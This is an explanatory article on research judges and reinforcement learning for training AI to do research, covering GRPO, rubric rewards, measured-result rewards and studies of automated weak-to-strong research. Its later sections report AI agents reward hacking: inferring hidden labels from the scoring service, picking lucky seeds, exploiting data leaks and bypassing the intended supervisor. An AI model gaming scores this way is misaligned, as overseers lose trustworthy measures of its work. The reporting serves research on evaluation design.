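# Automated judges of research quality and reinforcement learning on AI research

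## What is a research judge, and why might training an AI to do research need one?

A research judge is an AI system that scores or ranks research ideas, plans, experiments with their code, or finished papers. It is usually a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a prompt) that receives the work along with instructions on what to look for. Such a judge could help people sort submissions, but its more consequential use is in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and the model is changed to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

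Developers have used reinforcement learning to make models very good at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Much of AI research has no such check. No existing program can reliably score how worthwhile a proposed experiment is. If a research judge could give even a rough score, developers could train models on open-ended research much as they now train them on mathematics.

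### How a score changes a model

Suppose a language model receives a machine learning paper with one results figure removed, and has an hour to rebuild the experiment and redraw the figure. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a model on tasks of this kind, with eight attempts at each. An attempt, with all its steps, is called a rollout, and its score is its reward. The eight rollouts on one task might score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8.

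A common way to learn from these numbers is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an "advantage" $A_i$ by comparing it with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

The mean here is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.18.

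| Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.25 | −1.39 | strong push down |
| 0.3 (two rollouts) | −0.15 | −0.83 | push down |
| 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.28 | slight push down |
| 0.5 (two rollouts) | +0.05 | +0.28 | slight push up |
| 0.6 | +0.15 | +0.83 | push up |
| 0.8 | +0.35 | +1.94 | strong push up |

A push up means that training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words and commands in that rollout more probable on similar tasks. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to predict each attempt's score and compares the actual score with the prediction. GRPO compares the score with the group's average instead, so it doesn't need a second network.

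The full GRPO formula in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) also restrains changes to the model in two ways. The rollouts come from a slightly older copy of the model, so the update weights each one by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older copy. GRPO clips this ratio to limit how much one batch can change the model. A separate penalty grows as the model moves away from a frozen copy of the starting model.

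This calculation does not record why the best rollout was best. The basic method reinforces every step in that rollout equally, whether clever or pointless, and only repetition over many tasks separates good habits from accidents. The method therefore needs many scores. Falck and colleagues used ten tasks with eight rollouts each for every update, or roughly 37,000 rollouts over 460 updates.

Training also needs the scores within a group to differ. If all eight rollouts get 0.45, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, however many of the attempts were wrong. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens especially when tasks are much too easy or much too hard, and when the model's attempts are too alike. A pass-or-fail check has this problem on hard research tasks, because if all eight attempts fail, they all score zero. A judge that gives partial credit could score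 a nearly working experiment above a hopeless one.

But partial credit can also amplify noise, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If eight equally good rollouts get scores between 0.44 and 0.46 because the judge is slightly inconsistent, the division enlarges those differences until they affect training as much as the ones in the table. So the judge's scores need to vary across rollouts in a way that tracks quality.

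### Verifiable and judged rewards

A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check, such as a unit test, a proof checker or a measured loss (how badly a model predicts its data). The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that training on such rewards became the major new stage of building language models in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Training also requires more than a way to check results. In an earlier passage, which Willison (2025) also reproduces, Karpathy listed three conditions. The model must be able to start afresh and make many attempts, and some automated process must reward each attempt. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives online shopping as an example of a task that is easy to check but hard to practise. A developer can easily verify that an order went through, but Amazon would block a thousand copies of a model from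 practising on its real checkout page, so developers have to build imitation websites first. Patel calls the property that online shopping lacks "grindability".

A judged reward comes from an assessment of quality, often by a language model with a rubric, meaning a written list of criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual calculation as a weighted sum. The judge gives the response $y$ to task $x$ a score $s$ on each criterion $c_k$, and each criterion has a weight $w_k$:

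$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Suppose a rubric gives weight 0.5 to implementing the method, 0.3 to supporting the claim and 0.2 to honest reporting. An experiment with scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 1.0 on these gets a total of 0.75. Adding the weighted scores lets an attempt make up for a bad score on one criterion with good scores on others, and whoever writes the rubric decides how much by choosing the weights. Under these weights, a dishonest report lowers the total by at most 0.2.

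*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, ranks the signals that AI systems learn from. Proof checkers come first because they do not accept a false proof. Running the code comes next, which is reliable but incomplete, since a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Learned judges rank below that because they are limited by their own competence, and a model's confidence in its own answer comes last. The survey finds that systems have improved themselves most where the signal ranks highest, though it calls this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. In practice the categories mix, as when a judge runs an experiment's code before scoring it.

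### Why research is hard to score

Research can be hard to verify for at least four different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

A test of research quality may exist but take too much time and computation to run repeatedly. Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt* gives the example of scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model improves with more data, parameters and computation. The way to test whether such a formula is useful is to train a large model with its help and see whether the model comes out better. But this takes far longer and uses far more computation than measuring whether a tweak makes a tiny model train faster, so it isn't practical to do tens of thousands of times. Smaller experiments help to the extent that their results predict those of large ones.

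An idea's value may also become clear only years later, through what other people build on it. Spending more money does not shorten that wait, so a judge has to predict the outcome, perhaps by learning from old ideas whose outcomes are already known.

Experts sometimes disagree. Falck and colleagues asked researchers who had or were pursuing doctorates to rank the same attempts at replicating a figure. Agreement between two experts was only 0.30 on Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones. If there are no ties, this means two experts ordered a pair of attempts the same way about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The study picked tasks on which two automated judges disagreed most, so experts may agree more on typical tasks. But they disagreed this much even though they had the original figure to compare against. Averaging several opinions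 reduces this noise.

Averaging experts' ratings does not remove an error they all share. If every reviewer overrates proposals that resemble past successes, adding more reviewers will not help, and a judge trained to match them will learn the same error while scoring high on agreement with them. Tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong are called hard-to-supervise tasks. Some researchers worry that these include parts of AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend).

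### What a judge could score

A judge can evaluate a research project at several stages. At later stages it has more evidence, but each attempt has also used more resources.

At the earliest stage of research, a judge has only an idea to assess. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a judge trained on signals such as citations to tell which of two papers had more impact. That judge then provides the reward for training a second model to propose ideas. A research plan gives a judge more to assess, such as the choice of data, baselines and controls. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses a language model to grade research plans against a rubric made for each task.

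Once an experiment is done, a judge can use the code, logs and results to check whether the program did what the report describes. A finished paper adds claims about what the results mean, but producing the paper doesn't establish those claims. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, finds that published systems come with their code more often than with evidence that anyone verified their claims.

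In all of these cases, a person or a model has already proposed a candidate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* distinguishes evaluating a research direction from generating one. Evaluation looks like checking, and researchers can test a judge on it. Deciding which questions to consider in the first place doesn't look like checking, and neither does noticing that a question which still scores well is no longer worth asking. Both belong to research taste, the skill of choosing which questions, methods and experiments are worth pursuing. A judge of ideas can reward a model for better proposals, but the model could also become very good at satisfying outdated criteria.

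### Why judging may be easier than doing

A language model may be able to judge research that language models cannot yet do well, because checking work is often easier than doing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that preparing a task in advance can make it even easier to check. An answer key makes checking a competition mathematics answer trivial, and good test cases let someone check code without reading it line by line.

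A research judge can have several such advantages at once. In the replication tasks of Falck and colleagues, the judge gets the original figure, which the model being trained never receives. The judge also has the full record of the attempt and can rerun the code. Because it evaluates the attempt afterward, it only has to determine whether the chosen approach worked, not predict which of many approaches would.

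GRPO makes the judge's job even easier because it uses only comparisons within a group. If a judge is too harsh and takes 0.2 off all eight scores, the mean also falls by 0.2 and every advantage stays the same. Halving all the scores also leaves the advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation halves too. A judge can therefore be badly calibrated from one task to the next and still be useful, as long as the relative gaps between its scores for attempts at the same task are about right. Errors that favour some attempts over others, such as a bias towards confident prose, are harmful.

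*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* relies heavily on this asymmetry. The judge during training is the initial version of the model that is learning to write the plans, so the judge's only advantage is the rubric.

The difference in difficulty between judging research and doing it is smallest for new ideas. A judge reading a proposal has no code to run, no reference answer and no hindsight, so it has roughly the same information as the proposal's writer. Judging is easier than doing in replication, but that is only modest evidence that the same holds for choosing what to work on.

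### The argument in four premises

The case for training AI researchers with research judges comes down to this:

1. Reinforcement learning works where scoring is cheap and frequent.
2. Much of AI research lacks such scores.
3. Judges can supply them well enough to train on.
4. The skill that a model learns this way carries over to real research.

Falck and colleagues make a similar argument, as does *DeepInnovator* (2026), which says that scientific innovation lacks "oracle verifiers" and so needs subjective evaluation. It also warns that models can exploit a judge's surface preferences. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton argue that automating safety research will require models that are good at hard-to-verify tasks, including evaluating research ideas.

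The second premise is contested. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Patel that AI research is already "pretty verifiable". Developers can repeatedly give a model a few processors, ask it to train a small language model or image classifier faster, and measure the result. A researcher who wants to double training speed can also tell when they are halfway there. Patel objected that ideas like scaling laws take much longer to confirm. But in November 2026 he came much closer to Greenblatt's view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), arguing that AI companies care mainly about whether a new recipe measurably improves training or the resulting model, and hardly at all about theory for its own sake. If that is right, models might learn to do much of AI research without a research judge, and judges would matter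 mostly for the parts that can't be measured this way.

The fourth premise matters on either route. Greenblatt expects the transfer from small measured tasks to real AI research to be "pretty good, but not amazing". Judged tasks add another gap, because a model that has practised on hour-long replications, each scored partly against a known figure, would have to work on questions that nobody has answered.

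## Can measured results alone serve as the reward?

The case for research judges rests on the premise that much of AI research can't be scored easily and often. If ordinary experiments already produce enough numbers to train on, developers don't need a judge. Ryan Greenblatt and Dwarkesh Patel argued about this in August 2026. Several groups have now trained models on the measured results of machine learning experiments.

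### The debate between Greenblatt and Patel

The small measured tasks Greenblatt described to Patel could run on just eight H100s (Nvidia's data centre processors). A company can also name an algorithm and ask the model to get it working. Greenblatt presumes companies already train on some tasks like these and could make many more.

Greenblatt also thinks that improvements in machine learning tend to stack. If ten changes each cut training time by 10% and don't interfere with one another, together they cut it by about 65%. So a model that finds only small improvements could still make a lot of progress.

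Patel replied that the important ideas may be as slow and costly to check as scaling laws, and that a model practising on short tasks might never learn to look for them. He said AI had found counterexamples to mathematical conjectures but had not come up with anything like topology. The easy improvements may also be gone by 2030.

Greenblatt answered that machine learning is a shallow field. Anyone can explain scaling laws in a few minutes, which is not true of the deepest ideas in mathematics. In Greenblatt's view, current models lack a feel for which training experiments will work and which details will ruin them. Greenblatt gave the example of using reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step. Researchers could probably have got interesting results from this with GPT-3, years before they did, if they had got the fiddly details right. Patel asked why the many people working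 on reasoning in 2022 had to wait for more computing power. Greenblatt replied that bugs slowed them down, and that plentiful computing power makes up for badly chosen settings.

The two positions have different implications for judges. If models lack a feel for experiments, they might learn it by running thousands of them and seeing the measured results. If they lack the ability to come up with ideas that take years to prove useful, small measured tasks don't reward that ability.

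Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind by November. AI systems had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize, without being able to ask deep new questions. That inability matters less to AI companies than to mathematicians, because the companies want working recipes more than theory. This answers the worry about theory but does less to address the worry about cost, since checking a proof takes far less computation than checking whether a training recipe works on a large model.

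### Making experiments cheap enough to train on

Unit tests for ordinary software run in seconds, but a machine learning experiment has to train a model before there is a result to measure. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, timed code for tasks from Kaggle, a machine learning competition website. One execution took 196 seconds on average. Eight attempts at a single task, with 20 executions each, would take almost nine hours of machine time, and reinforcement learning needs thousands of attempts.

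Zhou and colleagues addressed this by generating tasks with tiny datasets. A language model reduces a real competition to its structure, moves it to a new subject and invents a hidden rule that links the data to the answers. A second model writes code to create the data. In one generated task, the severity of road damage in a picture depends on the proportion of pixels that lie on edges, and the code blurs the pictures to make this rule harder to find. Each task has 50 to 200 examples, compared with an average of about four million in the originals. This method produced 848 training tasks from 60 competitions, and the average execution time fell to 14 seconds.

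The reward is a sum of fixed parts:

| What the attempt achieves | Reward added |
|---|---|
| Correctly formatted reasoning steps | up to 0.1 |
| A valid output file | 0.3 |
| Beats the "median" threshold | 0.1 |
| Beats the "bronze" threshold | 0.2 |
| Beats the "silver" threshold | 0.2 |
| Beats the "gold" threshold | 0.1 |

An attempt that reaches bronze gets 0.7, and one that only produces a valid file gets 0.4. So measured results can give partial credit without a judge, as long as someone sets sensible thresholds.

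The trained models then tried 22 real competitions from MLE-Bench Lite, a benchmark that awards medals by comparing a model's score with the human leaderboard. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model won medals in 5 competitions, up from 3, while the 14-billion model went from 4 to 5 and the 30-billion model from 3 to 6. The paper correctly reports relative gains of up to 100.7% over the starting models, but these gains come from medals in only one to three more competitions per model.

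Generated tasks can also use real data. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) used GPT-5 to propose 1,000 research topics, match them to public datasets, and write starter code and a scoring program for each. After automated debugging, 555 tasks worked. GPT-5 never beat the starter code on 195 of them, even with up to 256 attempts per task. Some of those may be good hard problems, but others may have little room for improvement, because the automated check only established that a task runs and returns a finite number.

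Cai and colleagues kept the high-scoring attempts, about 17,000 out of 34,000, and trained smaller models to imitate them instead of using reinforcement learning. Scores on MLGym, a set of machine learning research tasks, rose by between 5.7% and 9.1%. The largest gain was 0.08 on a score of about 0.9, and the improved model's score had a standard deviation of 0.07 across three evaluation runs.

A developer can also charge the model for the time it uses. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, subtract a fee from each reward:

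$$\tilde r = r - \hat\rho\,\delta$$

Here $r$ is the measured score, $\delta$ is how long the experiment took and $\hat\rho$ is an estimate, from past attempts, of the reward a good attempt earns per unit of time. If that rate is 0.2 per hour, a script that scores 0.80 after two hours gets 0.40, while one that scores 0.75 after half an hour gets 0.65. With the same total time, this reward beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 19.2% on average across 20 of 22 Kaggle tasks, and by 85.7% on nanoGPT, a task about training a small language model. The drawback is that it teaches a model to avoid slow experiments, which are the ones Patel was worried about.

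Larger experiments still take a lot of compute. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on about 2,600 experimental records that took over 171,000 H100-hours to produce, or roughly 66 H100-hours each. To reduce the compute needed, it uses a language model to predict which experiments will work and runs only the promising ones. Giving the predictor notes from earlier experiments raised the best gain found under a fixed budget by 15.8%. Such a predictor is already a kind of research judge, and developers want one because measuring results takes too much compute.

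### Longer runs and delayed scores

Real machine learning work involves many experiments in a row, and a single score at the end reveals little about which decisions helped. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on attempts that can last 12 hours. They split each attempt into windows, each covering everything the model did between one experimental result and the next. Everything in a window receives the same reward.

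A window that ends in an error the model caused gets −1.0. A valid submission below the medal threshold gets −0.4, a bronze or silver gets 1.0, and a gold gets 2.0. The reward also rises by 0.2 if the score improved since the last valid submission, or drops by 0.2 if the score fell. Training uses these rewards directly, without GRPO's comparison with a group, so the model can learn from a window before the attempt is over.

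Du and colleagues measured the share of MLE-Bench Lite competitions in which each version won a medal:

| Training | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.9% |
| + imitating general coding and tool use | 47.0% |
| + imitating machine learning work by stronger models | 62.1% |
| then GRPO on whole attempts | 56.1% |
| or a PPO-style method on whole attempts | 60.6% |
| or rewards for each window | 72.7% |

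The final model matches Kimi-K3, a much larger system, in the same setup, but imitation accounts for 24 of the 35 points gained. An accurate reward isn't enough if training can't connect it to the decisions that led to it. Reinforcement learning with one score per attempt made the model worse, even though the scores were real measurements.

### Rewarding a model for its own ideas

In these tasks the model mostly improves a solution to a fixed problem. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to open-ended research in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. They showed a model a working program and asked for any kind of idea to improve it. A second system turned the idea into code, ran the experiment and returned the result as the reward.

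One program trained a small language model and was based on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to reach a fixed loss as fast as possible. The other used GRPO to make a model better at mathematics. Every update required running real experiments on a batch of ideas, with 128 ideas on eight processors each for the first program and 256 ideas on one processor each for the second.

The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on the mathematics program and from 0.194 to 0.246 on nanoGPT, but the best reward in each batch did not rise. The model had learned to propose safe ideas. At the start, 51 of the 128 nanoGPT ideas were one of two simple changes, either swapping one normalisation method for another or averaging nanoGPT's weights over the course of training. By the end, 119 were. The model's reasoning also got shorter, probably because longer reasoning tended to produce complicated ideas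 whose code failed.

The reward formula helps explain this. On nanoGPT the reward was one divided by the loss, and a failed experiment got zero. The unmodified program had a loss of 3.255, for a reward of 0.307. The best idea any model found in the study had a loss of 3.141, for a reward of 0.318. An idea that runs but changes nothing therefore gets 0.307 more than one that crashes, and the best idea adds only another 0.011. This means a model can raise its average reward far more by avoiding crashes than by finding better ideas.

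Si and colleagues had more success using the same scores for search. They showed stronger models the results of earlier ideas and asked for new ideas, without training the models. Within ten rounds this raised accuracy on the mathematics program from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best entry from a Stanford class with the same assignment (68.8%). On nanoGPT it cut the time to the target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, compared with the best human record of 2.1 minutes. The study did not test whether any of the discoveries work on larger models or other data.

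Another response is to change what training maximises. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) trains a model on a single problem while it is solving that problem, with an "entropic" objective that favours the highest rewards. The usual form of such an objective is

$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]$$

Suppose a cautious model always scores 0.5, while an adventurous one scores 0.3 nine times out of ten and 0.9 the other time. The cautious model has the higher average, 0.50 to 0.36, but with $\beta = 20$ the adventurous one has the higher entropic objective, 0.78 to 0.50. As $\beta$ grows, the objective depends increasingly on the best result alone. That suits a search for discoveries, provided the highest-scoring result really is good.

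### The luckiest rerun

A higher score often doesn't mean a better method. Training a model involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so running the same program twice gives slightly different scores. Suppose a new method has no effect, accuracy varies between reruns with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and someone runs the method eight times and reports the best result. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the useless method looks about 0.7 points better.

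| Number of reruns | Average apparent gain of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 points |
| 8 | 0.7 points |
| 128 | 1.3 points |

This can happen without cheating. A batch of 128 different useless ideas would produce the same 1.3-point winner, and an objective that favours the maximum would reinforce it.

The remedy is to rerun the winner with new random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices) and average the results. Eight new runs of the useless method would average zero, give or take 0.2 points. *Prime Agent* (2026) tested AI agents on a version of the speedrun over several days and counted a record only if it held for the average of eight seeds. It found that the software around the model made little difference to the final records compared with the noise.

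This means each measurement takes more compute. If a method is truly 0.3 points better than its rival and the noise is again 0.5, running each method once puts the better one ahead only about 66% of the time. Running each eight times raises that to 88%, but takes eight times the compute. Measured rewards are therefore noisy too, and small improvements are hard to distinguish from luck.

### How far the skill carries over

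Greenblatt's argument holds only if practice on small tasks makes models better at other research. The evidence so far is encouraging, but the tests resemble the training. Du and colleagues gave their model ten scientific tasks based on papers in Nature journals. It beat the published result on five, while the starting model beat none. But its training had included tasks made from 164 other papers in the same family of journals. In a test less similar to the training, the model wrote a program to help a small fixed model solve competition mathematics problems. The small model solved 43.7% of unseen problems with this program, compared with 23.3% with the starting model's program. Training by imitation alone raised the score to 38.1%, so reinforcement learning added 5.6 percentage points.

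Models can also fail to carry a skill from one piece of software to another. Zhou and colleagues ran their 30-billion-parameter model in two agent programs it had not trained with. The number of competitions in which it won medals rose from 4 to 6 in one program and stayed at 3 in the other.

The broadest gains come from training on ordinary programming. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports one training run on 1,700 expert-written tasks. The model improved by 4.7 to 20 points on all six outside benchmarks, four of which were released after the training data was complete. On projects that take hours, longer than anything in training, it finished 5 of 20, up from 1.

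Selecting on measured scores can improve an agent's software as well as its model. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a research agent rewrite its own code and kept the versions that did best on hidden tests. The improved agent also did better on four benchmarks not used for selection, including one on weather forecasting.

A smaller project shows how ambiguous such gains can be. Danau5tin's *ai-trains-ai trainer agent (LoRA adapter, step 34)* is a model trained to write training jobs for much smaller models, and rewarded according to how well those models performed. On a type of task it had never practised, its average reward rose from 0.399 to 0.545, then fell to 0.49 with further training. Each figure is an average of ten attempts. Among other things, the agent learned to choose the larger of the two small models available, which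 it did in 42% of jobs early on and 95% later. That choice is sensible, but it reflects knowledge of this particular task more than a research skill.

All these tests produce a numerical score within hours or days. They support Greenblatt's view of how skill spreads among measurable tasks, but they don't show whether it also spreads to research whose benefits take longer to appear.

### Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong study

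*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports the most detailed test on a safety problem. In this problem, a strong model learns from data that a weak model has labeled with some mistakes, and the aim is for the strong model to do as well as if the labels were correct. The setup stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

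The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}$$

If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, a student at 70% would have a PGR of 0.5. The task is outcome-gradable, meaning that success is a number that can be measured once the work is done. Most alignment research isn't like that, according to the study.

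The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion. Both were small enough that each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

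The agents did much better when each started with a different research direction. Otherwise they soon converged on a few approaches, much as the model of Si and colleagues had. They also did better without a fixed workflow, because they could then check an idea's main assumption with a small test before running a full experiment. Wen and colleagues suggest that if taste just means choosing directions that turn out well, a varied set of attempts might replace it.

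The comparison with the human baseline somewhat overstates the agents' performance, because they could submit as many answers as they liked for scoring on the test data and select whatever happened to do well. Results on fresh data are more informative. The researchers applied two of the agents' ideas to judging mathematical answers and computer code, allowing changes to settings but not to the method. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the strong model's first guesses, which the idea depends on, were worse.

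Wen and colleagues also tried one idea at production scale, with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training systems. They used a method that had scored 0.78, rather than the one that had scored 0.97. It estimates how often the weak model is wrong on each kind of example, combines the weak label with the strong model's own leaning, and trains on the corrected labels. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The strong model's leanings on the production data were too slight to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited these leanings poorly, since they tried only one way of doing so. We can't conclude from one attempt that such ideas fail at scale, but none has yet been shown to succeed.

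The agents also hacked the reward. They found accidental patterns in the data that revealed answers, and they tried many random seeds and built on the one that happened to score best. Some used the scoring service to work out the hidden labels. On the coding task, some ran the code to see whether it worked, which gives the right answer but bypasses the weak supervisor that the study was about. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they fixed one exploit, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours. Some of the shortcuts also worked on test data meant to be unlike the training data, so a high score there didn't rule out a shortcut.

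Outsiders would usually have trouble finding such problems. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, developers typically release a research agent's model and training data without a version of the reward that others can rerun.

Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research on outcome-gradable problems is already practical, and that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving to designing evaluations that agents can improve on for a long time without overfitting. Even with such evaluations, a company choosing a method for production would also care whether it runs efficiently and fits with existing systems, which they describe as fuzzier rewards. So the second premise holds, but more narrowly than its supporters usually claim. Plenty of AI research can be scored once someone has chosen a measure, but choosing a good measure is itself research that has no ready-made score.

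## Can a judge pick out good research ideas and plans?

A judge of ideas has no results to evaluate, so developers need some other sign of quality to train it on. They have tried citation counts, criteria taken from published papers, and the outcomes of experiments other people have run.

### Citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* forms 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million preprints. The papers in each pair come from the same field and period, but one has many more citations. A model named Scientific Judge reads both papers' titles, abstracts and dates and predicts which paper has more citations. During training, it gets a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

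The test presents each pair twice, in opposite orders, and an answer counts only if it is right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, or 50% if the model kept the same guess both times. The 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training and about the same as GPT-5.4 (81.6%). It did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. Although it had trained only on citations, it also correctly predicted 88.5% of the time which of two conference submissions got better review scores. Training still raised scores by 8 to 12 points on pairs matched for authors and institutions, or for topic, so the judge learned more than which labs and subjects are popular.

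The judge then supplied the reward for a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a recent highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up. The judge compares every idea in a group with every other, and an idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. In a group of eight, an idea that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 0.71.

After training, the 30-billion-parameter Thinker's ideas beat those of its starting model for 81.5% of the test papers. The same training with an ordinary language model as the judge, not trained on citations, reached 73.0%. So most of the improvement came from optimising for what an ordinary language model already rates highly. The citation data added 8.5 points, and 12.5 points on papers published later.

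Three other language models decided these contests by majority vote. In a second comparison, Thinker competed against the same three models and won 54.2% of the time on average, but only 43.0% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. These results show that a model can learn to write proposals that other models predict will have more impact. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the results don't show whether the proposals would work.

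Citations wouldn't settle whether a judge can pick out good research ideas. They mostly measure how much attention other researchers give a paper, which depends on its topic and timing as well as its quality. In one example, the judge correctly predicted that a paper about an optimisation algorithm would be cited more than one about generating training data, reasoning that optimisation algorithms stay relevant for longer. That is a sensible way to predict citations, but it doesn't assess whether either method works. The judge also rarely sees failures, because researchers seldom publish ideas that didn't work.

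Citations also average over the preferences of people who disagree. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seven researchers in quantum algorithms compared pairs of proposals. Their preferences differed sharply and were sometimes opposite for the same pair. A model trained on average preferences might push all its users towards the same research directions.

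Some tests of taste have the same weakness. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on how well they could reproduce a "taste" score for 300 papers in six disciplines. Citations make up 29.5% of that score, the journal's prestige 15.3%, and the size and international spread of the team 10.1%. The rest covers things like novelty and breadth of references. One 1998 physics paper on cooling trapped atoms gets 79 out of 100 for disruptiveness but only 14 for its team, and 46 overall. The same work by a large international team could have scored almost nine points more. Models generally did better when they could query databases of citations and authors, which is unsurprising because the score is partly built from that kind of data.

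### Rubrics taken from papers

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* builds training tasks from published papers, since each contains a problem and a solution that its authors found worth reporting. One language model reads a paper and writes a research goal, a list of criteria for a good plan and a sample solution. A second model filters the results. The machine learning part of the dataset has 6,872 goals for training.

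One goal asks for a way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some of the ten criteria repeat requirements stated in the goal, such as full automation, while others add requirements it doesn't state, such as a way to tell when to stop revising. A plan meets a criterion only if the relevant part also follows seven general guidelines, such as being specific and well justified. The reward is the fraction of criteria met, with a penalty for plans over 750 words. Without a length limit, the model learned to write much longer plans, since these are more likely to touch on every criterion.

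Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans from the model before and after training. They covered 100 goals, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes per comparison.

| What the experts compared | Preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcome | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
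| Feasibility | 36.4% |

This is better evidence than one model's opinion of another's work. The average rating rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, but when all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model 31 times and the starting model twice. The conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds that experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals.

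The low marks for feasibility probably come from the judge used in training, a copy of the starting model. It was bad at noticing unnecessary cost and effort, so it rewarded increasingly elaborate plans, and after about 120 training steps its scores diverged from those of a stronger judge. Even a jury of three leading models agreed only modestly with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). As with noisy replication scores, a judge can be unreliable on a single plan and still push training in a useful direction on average.

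Giving the judge specific criteria made a large difference in tests with a smaller model. Reinforcement learning raised the share of criteria the model's plans met from 12.0% to 29.7% when the judge had those criteria, but only to 20.9% when it had just the general guidelines. Training the model to imitate the sample solutions instead lowered the share to 3.4%.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, point out a flaw in this approach. When one model extracts the goal and the criteria from the same text, many criteria repeat the goal, so a plan can earn some of its reward by paraphrasing the goal. They found that a reader could infer 31.3% of the criteria in the machine learning dataset from the goal alone. Some overlap is reasonable, because a plan should respect its stated constraints, but the overlapping criteria don't reward insight.

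PaperGym writes each question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experimental design. Some candidate criteria come from the question alone and others from the question and answer together. A model then keeps the ten most important. The share of criteria that a reader could infer from the question fell to 3.7%. The dataset has 20,000 tasks, about half from computer science and the rest from physics and economics.

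Training has two stages. In the first, the learner writes a plan, and a copy of the model that is given the criteria computes its own probabilities for each next word. Training moves the learner's probabilities towards the copy's, so the learner gets guidance throughout the plan instead of one score at the end. In the second stage, GRPO rewards complete plans for meeting the criteria. The two stages together raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on five benchmarks from 33.7 to 38.6. GRPO alone raised it to 35.9, and GPT-5.1 scored 54.5. Models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters also gained about five points from the two stages.

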